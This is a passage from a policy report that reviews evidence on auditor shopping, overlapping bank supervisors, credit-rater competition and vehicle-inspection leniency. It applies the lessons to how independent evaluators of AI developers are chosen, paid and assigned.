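Experimenters have tested how much auditor shopping matters by changing who chooses the auditor and checking whether the reports become more accurate. Most of the tests were in laboratories, but the most important one involved 473 working factories.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

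The formal rules were strict. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements for what they were paid.

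The experiment covered every plant in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.

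In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The researchers had raised the money in the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into such a fund, or whether they would try to influence it if they did.

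Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, the dust and droplets in chimney gases, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a reading just under the limit than to measure a low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

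The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the drop did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

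Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, or 0.11 to 0.14 below when the most extreme readings are capped. The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This was because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

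Audits became more accurate under the new system, but plants were not significantly more likely to file them. In each year, 30% of plants under the new system filed no audit, compared with 26% and then 36% under the old one, and neither difference was statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding the audit altogether. Plants were legally required to file and could in principle be closed for failing to do so, but some still did not.

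The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including plants' clean-up spending, and produced benefits worth $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research, the regulator's leaders approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the change to the experiment. Whether the improvement lasts is less certain, because the experiment covered only two years and, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge, the people who repeat the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

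### Is it the choosing or the paying?

The Gujarat reform is a familiar example of paying auditors from a common pool, but it changed four things at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not have worked alone. If plants could still have chosen their auditors, they could have picked lenient ones even when the money came from a pool, and repeat readings would have had less effect because a reputation for leniency would still have won business. Higher pay without any checking would have given auditors more money to keep or hand back to the plant. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of measuring would have had little reason to measure.

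The researchers have some evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings. When the bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. The evidence that repeat readings had their own effect is tentative. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the pool.

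A laboratory experiment comes closer to separating who chooses the auditor from who pays. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play firms and auditors. Each firm was either good or bad, but the auditor could not directly observe which. The auditor saw a set of plates, some damaged, as imperfect evidence of the firm's type, then reported the firm as good or bad. Firms gained from a good report, while a non-profit organisation gained from accurate reports and lost from wrong ones.

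In one version of the experiment, the firm chose its auditor after seeing how often each candidate had given good reports, and also paid the fee. In another, the firm paid but the computer assigned it an auditor at random. In the last, the auditor was assigned at random and the fee did not come from the firm. The fee was always 60 tokens, and each group had two auditors and two firms. An auditor matched with the firm that chose first saved 50 tokens in costs, so the auditors competed for that firm. A second study, with new participants, reduced this saving to 25 tokens. The first study had 100 auditors and the second had 90, and each auditor played six rounds.

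| Who chose and paid the auditor | Good reports, first study | Good reports, second study | Good reports in the second study when the evidence pointed to a bad firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm chose and paid | 74% | 69% | 42% |
| Firm paid, random match | 60% | 64% | 20% |
| Firm did neither | 64% | 62% | 21% |

Auditors were more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them, but not when it only paid them. The overall differences in the second study were too small to rule out chance, but the gap was clear when the evidence against the firm was strong, which is when an accurate report matters most. Auditors chosen by the firm were no more likely than the others to believe that it was good, so they do not seem to have fooled themselves. Pensamiento and Valdés attribute the leniency partly to reciprocity, because it was concentrated among auditors whom the first firm had picked or who said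 they felt a strong obligation to their client.

When firms could choose their auditor, they shopped for lenient ones. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time won the favoured client in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. A purely selfish auditor would have given a good report every time, because a wrong report carried only a 5% chance of losing 25 tokens. Competition for clients made auditors less honest, but in the second study even auditors chosen by the firm gave a bad report more than half the time when the evidence called for one.

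These results suggest that a developer could pay for its own audit without much harm, as long as someone else chose the auditor. But the firms in the experiment had to pay a fixed fee and could not haggle, delay or offer more work later. A developer that negotiates its evaluator's contract has more influence over the evaluator than those firms had over their auditors.

Two experiments in financial auditing also suggest that it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor in experimental markets. When investors held this power instead of managers, auditors compromised their independence significantly less often, and there was some evidence that the market as a whole gained. Investors want accurate accounts because they lose money on bad ones. A customer or insurer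 that would bear the cost of an AI failure might have a similar motive, but it would also need to be able to recognise a good auditor.

Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, instead had an independent third party hire the auditors and explicitly told the auditors that they were working for the investors. Audit quality rose significantly even though the third party hired at random, and rose further when hiring took auditors' past accuracy into account. Because the experiment introduced third-party hiring and the explicit instruction together, it does not show how much each contributed. The further gain from considering accuracy fits the jump in Gujarat when the bonus began.

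None of these experiments had two auditors examine the same firm together. The European Commission has suggested that such joint audits would make auditors more sceptical by increasing their accountability. Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander note in *Who's Watching?* that research on company records has not found the expected improvement in audit quality.

### When silence works

A firm can still mislead an honest auditor by leaving out information. In theory, a sceptical audience can prevent this. Suppose that products score from 1 to 5, each score is equally common, and sellers can either reveal their true score or say nothing. If buyers treat silence as a score of 1, every seller with a higher score will reveal it. But if buyers treat silence as a score of 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will say nothing. The silent products then have an average score of 1.5, so buyers overrate them by an average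 of one point.

Real audiences are closer to the second case. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender decided whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected a milder reaction to silence withheld more.

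People outside an AI developer seldom find out what a missing test result would have shown, so they rarely get the feedback that might make them more suspicious. An overseer that examined several developers over several years might learn faster, because it would come to know what a complete report looks like.

### From smokestacks to AI models

Duflo and colleagues could identify false reports because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. Evaluators can check some claims about AI models in a similar way. In the earlier invented case, the developer's partial report listed 3 failures in 200 runs. A second evaluator could repeat the 200 runs with the same model and instructions. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, as reported, the repeat test would produce 7 failures or fewer about 99% of the time. If the true rate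 were 7%, that would happen only about 3% of the time. A developer would therefore take a risk by reporting a false figure.

But repeating the test would not reveal the round that the developer had left out. Gujarat's auditors could leave out less because the regulator had specified which pollutants to measure and where. An AI regulator could specify the tests too, but it would have to know which dangers to look for. Developers could also prepare for the tests, just as plants in Gujarat knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls that day.

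Other safety work doesn't produce readings that can be compared. If a second researcher had repeated METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, the two might have found different vulnerabilities without either being wrong. A bonus for matching the second researcher's findings would therefore make little sense, and could encourage evaluators to guess what their colleagues would say. Repeating weeks of expert work also costs far more than taking another water sample.

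The small number of AI developers and qualified evaluators would weaken random assignment too. In the second year in Gujarat, 27 audit firms worked under the new system, so each had on average about a one in 27 chance of drawing a particular plant. If there were only three qualified AI evaluators, each would have a one in three chance of drawing a given developer every year, and the developer could reward a lenient evaluator with easier access the next time they met. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. Evaluators of a frontier developer would probably need that time, but longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become close. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough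 without regulatory oversight.

Random assignment also requires an authority that can impose it. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to accept an auditor it had not chosen, whereas an AI developer can turn away a private evaluator. A proposal to fund AI auditors from a common pool would still let developers choose or refuse their auditors unless it also specified who assigns the auditors and required developers to admit them.

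## Evidence from banks with more than one supervisor

American bank supervisors can impose an examiner on a bank, and state and federal examiners take turns at most state-chartered banks. Banks are chartered by either a state or the national government. A state-chartered bank is supervised by its state's banking department and by a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The state and federal examiners usually alternate every 12 months at larger banks and every 18 months at smaller ones. Because the order follows a schedule, researchers can compare what the same bank reports under each examiner without worrying that riskier banks attracted the stricter one.

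### The same bank under two examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners at 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ends in a confidential rating, called CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. It affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether the bank may merge or open branches. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination are in the rotation, so the comparison provides little evidence about banks already in serious trouble.

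Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average, equivalent to a rating one point worse in about one examination out of ten. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

The banks' own accounts changed too. For every $100 million of loans, the average bank reported about $1.16 million as nonperforming, meaning that payments were at least 90 days late or the bank had stopped counting the interest as income. It reported about $38,000 more after a federal examination than after a state one. A borrower's ability to repay hardly depends on which examiner last visited the bank, so the bank would probably have reported the extra bad loans later anyway. The difference is only about 3%, but banks began adjusting their reported bad loans and profits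 in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which makes the two periods look more alike.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the state examiners' leniency. Concern for the local economy is the best supported. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. A lack of expertise also seems to have mattered, since states with more experienced examiners gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

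They found no support for the third explanation, corruption. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because those examiners were more capable. So the models of collusion described earlier would explain little of the gap. An AI regulator could come under similar pressure wherever a developer is a large local employer, even if nobody offers it a favour.

### How examinations correct the accounts

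Banks file quarterly accounts, known as call reports, which supervisors use to monitor them between examinations. *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) compared the original reports with later revisions. Banks were more likely to understate their losses when performing badly, and examinations led them to restate their results to show greater financial difficulty.

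Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, studied whether strict supervisors obtain more of these corrections. Restatements measure disclosure more closely than ratings do, because a restatement replaces something the bank had reported wrongly. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the sample covered American commercial banks from 2001 to 2010, and the researchers focused on errors that had inflated a bank's capital. They judged how strict each state regulator was by comparing its ratings with federal ratings of the same banks.

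Banks with a stricter state regulator were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and to report lower income. The effect was strongest at banks with riskier assets. It grew in 2007, when the first signs of the housing crisis appeared, and weakened after 2008, perhaps because even lax regulators had started to examine banks more closely.

These banks also had a federal supervisor, yet the state regulator's strictness still made a difference, so federal examiners did not catch everything that lax state regulators missed. Adding a strict overseer therefore does not fully make up for a lenient one. The number of restatements may understate the effect of strict regulators, since a bank that expects a thorough examination has more reason to file accurate figures initially.

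Strict and lenient states could differ in other ways, such as the kinds of loans their banks make. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, linked revisions of bank reports to supervision more directly because they knew when each examination took place and which agency led it. Using confidential records from 2000 to 2023, they found that banks became much more likely to revise an earlier report immediately after an examination, especially if they were in trouble. In a 2026 presentation, Correia and colleagues added that revisions were more likely after federal examinations than after state ones.

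After examinations, failing banks revised their reports to include losses they had left out. These revisions account for up to half of the fall in the banks' capital over their last five years.

Examiners were better at identifying banks about to fail than at predicting failures years ahead. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, their ratings would pick out the failing bank about 96% of the time, compared with 94% for a model based on the banks' accounts. For failures four to five years away, the figures were 66% for the ratings and 78% for the accounts. But the accounts partly reflect the examiners' work, because supervision makes troubled banks recognise their losses, as Correia and colleagues point out.

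Examiners also use information that never reaches the public. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) predicted supervisory ratings from public data with 70% to 80% accuracy. The predictions matched the ratings more closely where examiners had less access to private information, for example because they were based farther from the bank. Examiners in close contact with a bank apparently learn things that its published figures don't show.

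All these corrections depend on two advantages that most overseers of AI developers lack. Bank supervisors can compel a bank to show the loan files behind a figure, and accounting rules define what the figure should include. An examiner who finds an overdue loan in the wrong column can therefore require the bank to move it.

### Examining together or taking turns

Before the rotation, many state-chartered banks faced both a state and a federal examination every year. To reduce this burden, Congress passed the Riegle Act of 1994, which led federal agencies to accept state examinations as substitutes for their own. In effect, state and federal agencies pooled their audits by relying on each other's work.

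Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that moved to alternating examinations with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that specialise in property lending), which had not made this change. Over the next two years, the alternating banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the others. Their reported nonperforming loans fell by about $150,000 for every $100 million of loans, roughly four times the difference between federal and state examiners' turns. The reform also reduced their expenses.

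This is good evidence that the change made supervision more lenient, but it does not show how much a second examiner contributes. The banks lost half their federal examinations, and also had fewer examinations in total. A bank that went from two strict examinations a year to one might have changed in the same way.

When both agencies examined a bank in the same year, the stricter one probably set the standard. Agarwal and colleagues assume this because a bank that met only the state's standard would have kept failing its federal examination, and they don't see that happening. Once the agencies took turns, the outcome fell between their standards. Ratings tended to worsen after federal visits and partly recover after state ones. Agarwal and colleagues treat these recoveries as state examiners undoing federal decisions, although a bank may sometimes have fixed the problem between visits.

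A lenient examiner and a tough one could in theory learn more together, if fear of the tough one led the bank to confide in the lenient one. Agarwal and colleagues found this "good cop/bad cop" explanation unlikely. The supervision experts they consulted knew of no extra information that banks disclosed because the agencies differed. Any such benefit should also have existed before 1994, when banks already dealt with both agencies.

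The order in which supervisors examine a bank can have lasting effects. Correia and colleagues studied banks that the rotation happened to assign to a federal or a state examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors were soon so short of staff that they concentrated on banks already identified as troubled. A bank that had passed a lenient examination could therefore escape close attention for years.

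Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. Under stricter supervision, failing banks also closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. The drawback was that loan growth between 2008 and 2013 was about 6 percentage points lower.

Banks under stricter supervision reported less capital but were probably stronger than they appeared in their accounts, because they valued their assets more cautiously and paid out less in dividends.

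### Leaving the work to someone else

Overseers also seem to do less when another is checking the same company. Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, studied a rule change that removed outside assurance of some banks' internal controls. Supervisors then examined those controls for longer and gave lower ratings. During examinations, the banks reported more loans on which they had stopped counting interest as income, but they did not report more overdue loans. This suggests that supervisors had become stricter rather than that borrowers had become worse.

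Auditors appear to rely on bank supervisors. *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?* (2017) compared banks with similar companies that had no bank supervisor. Audits of banks cost less and finished sooner, particularly where supervision was more intense, which suggests that auditors put in less effort. Banks still had fewer accounting problems overall, but they were more likely to manage their earnings in two ways that supervisors did not much care about. Free riding may therefore do the most harm on subjects that each overseer wrongly expects the other to cover.

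### When a bank can leave its supervisor

Having several supervisors weakens oversight more if a bank can choose between them. A bank can switch its main federal supervisor by changing its charter or its membership of the Federal Reserve System. The choices are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks. Until 2011 a bank could also become a thrift under the Office of Thrift Supervision, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say that Countrywide moved because the Comptroller's office had increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked one type of mortgage that Countrywide offered.

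*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) uses differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge to isolate the effect of switching. Banks received better ratings after switching to either a state or a national charter. Banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating. A good rating from a new supervisor was therefore a less reliable sign of safety, either because the supervisor was generous to attract banks or because it did not yet know them well.

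Banks may also switch supervisors to exploit a new examiner's unfamiliarity with them. In an early study reported in American Banker's *Research Scan*, the economist Richard Rosen found that banks that changed charters between 1980 and 1993 performed worse than similar banks that did not. He suggested that their managers might be hiding bad news from the government by getting examiners who did not know the bank.

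Rosen's later work was more favourable to switching. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) found that regulators seem to specialise, so a bank that changes its strategy can perform better by moving to one that suits it. Switching also let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and tried to minimise their own effort. These benefits are compatible with Rezende's findings, because a bank can perform better under a more suitable regulator and still get too generous a rating from it. Some banks also switch for ordinary business reasons. *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026) gives the example of a bank that wants a national charter because it plans to expand.

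A regulator may become more lenient even if few banks leave. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between state and federal ratings was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay state regulators more, because fees are proportional to assets, and can more easily afford to switch. But they also employ more local people and are harder to understand, which might also explain the wider gap. States with more lenient regulators also attracted more new banks.

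A bank that leaves one supervisor must accept another with legal powers, whereas an AI developer can turn away a private evaluator without replacing it. But a developer cannot avoid a regulator such as the European AI Office by choosing another one for the same market.

### Replacing several supervisors with one

Overlapping supervision can fail even when the supervisors have legal powers. Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in 2008 under the oversight of both the OTS and the FDIC. A congressional investigation largely blamed inconsistent oversight by the two agencies, which had delayed action, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The government closed the OTS in 2011 and moved its banks to stricter supervisors. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that these banks then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%, especially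 if they were well capitalised or had changed their management practices. Stricter supervision therefore does not always reduce lending, although it did during the financial crisis.

Banks could still choose between regulators after the lenient OTS merged into the Comptroller's office, and many small banks reportedly moved from federal to state charters. According to a law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed, state regulators attracted such banks because they were closer and offered "more customized treatment".

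In 2014, the European Central Bank reviewed the quality of assets at the euro area's largest banks before taking over their direct supervision from national authorities. *Stressed Banks?* used detailed records of banks' loans and securities and found that the banks under review cut their riskier loans and securities after the review was announced. Investors outside the banking system took on much of the risk. The new supervisor therefore examined the banks when they were unusually cautious. Once the review was over, they bought riskier securities again, though they did not return to riskier lending.

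Surprise examinations are harder to prepare for. Correia and colleagues cite work by Passalacqua and colleagues showing that Italian banks were more likely to reclassify loans as nonperforming after unexpected examinations. A single supervisor that announces its examinations could therefore learn less than one of several supervisors that examines banks unannounced. The asset review does not show whether centralisation itself improved disclosure, because the banks were responding to an unusually public inspection as well as to a new supervisor.

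Before the European change, Agarwal and colleagues warned that national supervisors would know their banks best but be tempted to protect them, particularly in a recession. They recommended preset triggers that would let a more distant supervisor intervene, especially at large banks and in hard times.

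## Evidence from auditors and raters who share or compete for clients

Credit raters, vehicle inspectors and company auditors have less power than bank supervisors over those they judge, who usually pay them and can often switch to a competitor. Private evaluators of AI developers depend on their clients' goodwill in a similar way, so these older trades offer useful evidence on what happens when overseers compete for a client or share one.

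### A third rater for corporate bonds

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated American corporate bond ratings. Fitch, a smaller rival, grew quickly after new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it merged with or bought several competitors. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch's share of ratings grew more in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 8% in 1995–2000 to 28% in 2001–2006 in construction, but only from 12% to 15% in transport by air, water, truck and pipeline. Becker and Milbourn checked whether the two established agencies rated companies differently in the industries and years where Fitch had a larger share.

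The established agencies gave more generous ratings where Fitch had a larger share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better than expected, such as A instead of A−. The figure was one in nine when the researchers compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, and one in 17 for individual bonds. The effect was stronger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

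Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share (13%), companies with S&P's lower, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with its higher, "investment" grades. Where Fitch had a large share (31%), they were only 2.2 times as likely. The sample contained just 186 defaults, so these ratios are imprecise, but the link between ratings and the interest rates that investors demanded also weakened by about a third.

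Ratings shopping cannot easily explain this. S&P and Moody's rate practically every taxable corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could not hide a bad rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn argue that competition made a reputation for accuracy less valuable. Being strict costs a rater money now, which it recovers through future fees, but a new rival would take some of those fees. Mistakes are also slow to emerge, because agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before they fall due. If this explanation is right, making every rating public would stop clients from hiding bad ratings but would not stop raters from softening them.

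A company that refuses to pay for a rating also withholds private information. Rating agencies still rate it, but they consider that information only if it pays. Similarly, an AI evaluator could test a publicly sold model without the developer's permission, but it would learn little about models that only the developer's staff use.

A third opinion can also weaken a standard because of how readers combine the opinions. Until July 2005, a leading bond index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings to decide whether a bond was investment grade. It then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. A bond that Moody's and S&P placed on opposite sides of the investment-grade line had previously counted as speculative, but a favourable rating from Fitch would now make it investment grade. Becker and Milbourn found that the bonds Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings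 from the other two agencies, which suggests that companies disappointed with those ratings were keener to get a third.

Researchers disagree about whether competition caused the more generous ratings. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relation between that share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. They concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

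Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such explanations. Fitch had not grown faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning more, and companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its position in 1995, reasoning that it had the most room to grow where it started small. This method gave a larger effect, about half a rating step. But industries where Fitch started small may differ from the rest in other ways that later affected their ratings, so the method does not rule out other explanations.

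Evidence from other countries mostly agrees with Becker and Milbourn's. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and japan* (2023) summarises a study that found that the global agencies rate more strictly where they have more market power. After American regulators recognised a Japanese competitor, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings of companies elsewhere.

The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS appeared to be relatively lenient, so a lenient entrant does not always make the others more lenient. Closer regulation also weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

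### More garages, more passes

Vehicle inspections provide much more evidence. In New York State, licensed private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by the state, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages cannot undercut each other, but they can offer motorists a better chance of passing. They have reason to, because most of their profit comes from later repairs and servicing, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

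Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each garage and allowed for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so each additional competitor led garages to pass just over one in every 100 cars they would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six competitors.

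The researchers in Gujarat had a second team to repeat the tests, but Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates. They therefore needed to show that areas with more garages did not simply have cleaner cars or better mechanics. One check used 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

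A difference in the rules for older and newer cars provided another check. The test reads fault codes from a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so it was easier to get an older car through by erasing its codes. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

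Competition therefore corrupted the test mainly where the rules left room for manipulation. Evaluators of AI models have far more discretion than a mechanic reading a car's computer. If they competed for developers' business, tightening the test procedure might improve accuracy as much as limiting the number of evaluators.

New garages reacted especially strongly to competition. With no competitors nearby, garages in their first year were almost one percentage point stricter than established ones. But their pass rates rose by about 0.29 points with each competitor, compared with 0.07 for established garages. With five nearby competitors, a new garage would be slightly more lenient than an established one. New garages badly needed customers, since 40% of them closed within a year and another 34% in the year after that.

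Garages kept competing in this way even though the state audited them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every garage, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A licensing authority for AI auditors would have far fewer firms to watch, but it would find it harder to tell a lenient verdict from an honest difference of opinion.

### A stricter newcomer in insurance

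Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told American regulators in 2002 that new rating agencies tend to attract clients by offering higher ratings. His company had an obvious interest in keeping competitors out, but the results for bonds and garages partly support his warning. However, when S&P began to rate insurance companies, it was stricter than the established agency.

A.M. Best was almost the only rater of American insurers for most of the 20th century. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It gave full ratings to only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but rated more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) estimates each insurer's chance of failing within a year from insurers' accounts and records of past failures, and then compares the two agencies' ratings from 1989 to 2000.

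Between 1989 and 1998, insurers that asked S&P for a rating had an average estimated chance of failure 56% lower than that of insurers rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average ratings were very similar. When both agencies rated the same insurer in the same year, they agreed 58% of the time. S&P gave the lower rating in 38% of cases and the higher one in 4%. Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standards were stricter by 0.43 of a grade on a four-grade scale, after allowing for insurers' choice of whether to approach S&P.

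The comparison relies on matching the two agencies' scales by their verbal descriptions. For example, S&P's AAA is matched with A.M. Best's top grade. A different matching would change the exact figure, but Doherty and colleagues got similar overall results with the alternatives they tried.

An insurer may pay for a stricter judgement to distinguish itself from riskier insurers with the same grade. If one of A.M. Best's grades contains five insurers with a 0.1% chance of failing within a year and five with a 0.5% chance, a customer who knows only the grade will assume that each has a 0.3% chance. The five safer insurers lose business as a result, and will pay for a rating that the others could not get. S&P could sell them one only by setting a higher standard. As this account predicts, insurers that were safer than the median for their A.M. Best grade were more likely to seek an S&P rating.

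A.M. Best also began to reveal more in 1992, when it split its top grade into A++ and A+ and made a similar split lower down its scale. The average chance of failure was 0.18% for insurers rated A++ and 0.27% for those rated A+, so the split gave customers real information. Doherty and colleagues do not regard the timing as proof that A.M. Best was responding to S&P, but it fits their theory.

This case is a poor fit for Bouvard and Levy's model, described earlier, in which certifiers that share clients lose their reason to be strict. Almost every insurer that bought an S&P rating already had one from A.M. Best, so S&P was selling a second rating and needed to make it different from the first. A new AI evaluator might likewise set itself apart by offering a harder test to developers with strong safety practices.

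A voluntary test of this kind would still leave out the developers that most need it. In the study's data, insurers with an A.M. Best rating also had one from S&P in only about 11% of cases. From 1991, S&P also published ratings that insurers had not requested, using only public data. These did not clearly make insurers more likely to request a full rating, which involved sharing private information with S&P. An AI evaluator that tests public models without permission should therefore not assume that its reports will persuade developers to give it more access.

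Raters that depend on fees can be stricter than regulators. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that the rating agency A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital rules did. The agency also gave insurers a lasting incentive to manage that risk better.

### When investors pay the second rater

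The evidence most relevant to disclosure comes from Egan-Jones, an American rating agency that charges investors instead of the companies it rates. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in the company's credit risk. According to a CFA Institute digest of the study, the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes. S&P apparently took more care when investors could compare its rating with one the company had not paid for.

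*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* used the fact that Egan-Jones, a rating agency which investors pay, began to cover companies at different times, and found that its coverage led managers to volunteer more bad news. The effect was stronger where the agencies paid by issuers tended to inflate their ratings, and where managers had more reason to hide problems. This is close to the question of whether an extra overseer gets a company to disclose more, and in this case it did. A manager has less to gain from silence if someone outside the company's control is likely to warn investors anyway.

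Neither comparison is a true experiment, because nobody assigned Egan-Jones to companies at random. It may have started covering some companies just as investors became worried about them, and that worry, rather than the new coverage, could have prompted both S&P and the managers to act. The contrast between companies with more and less to hide makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

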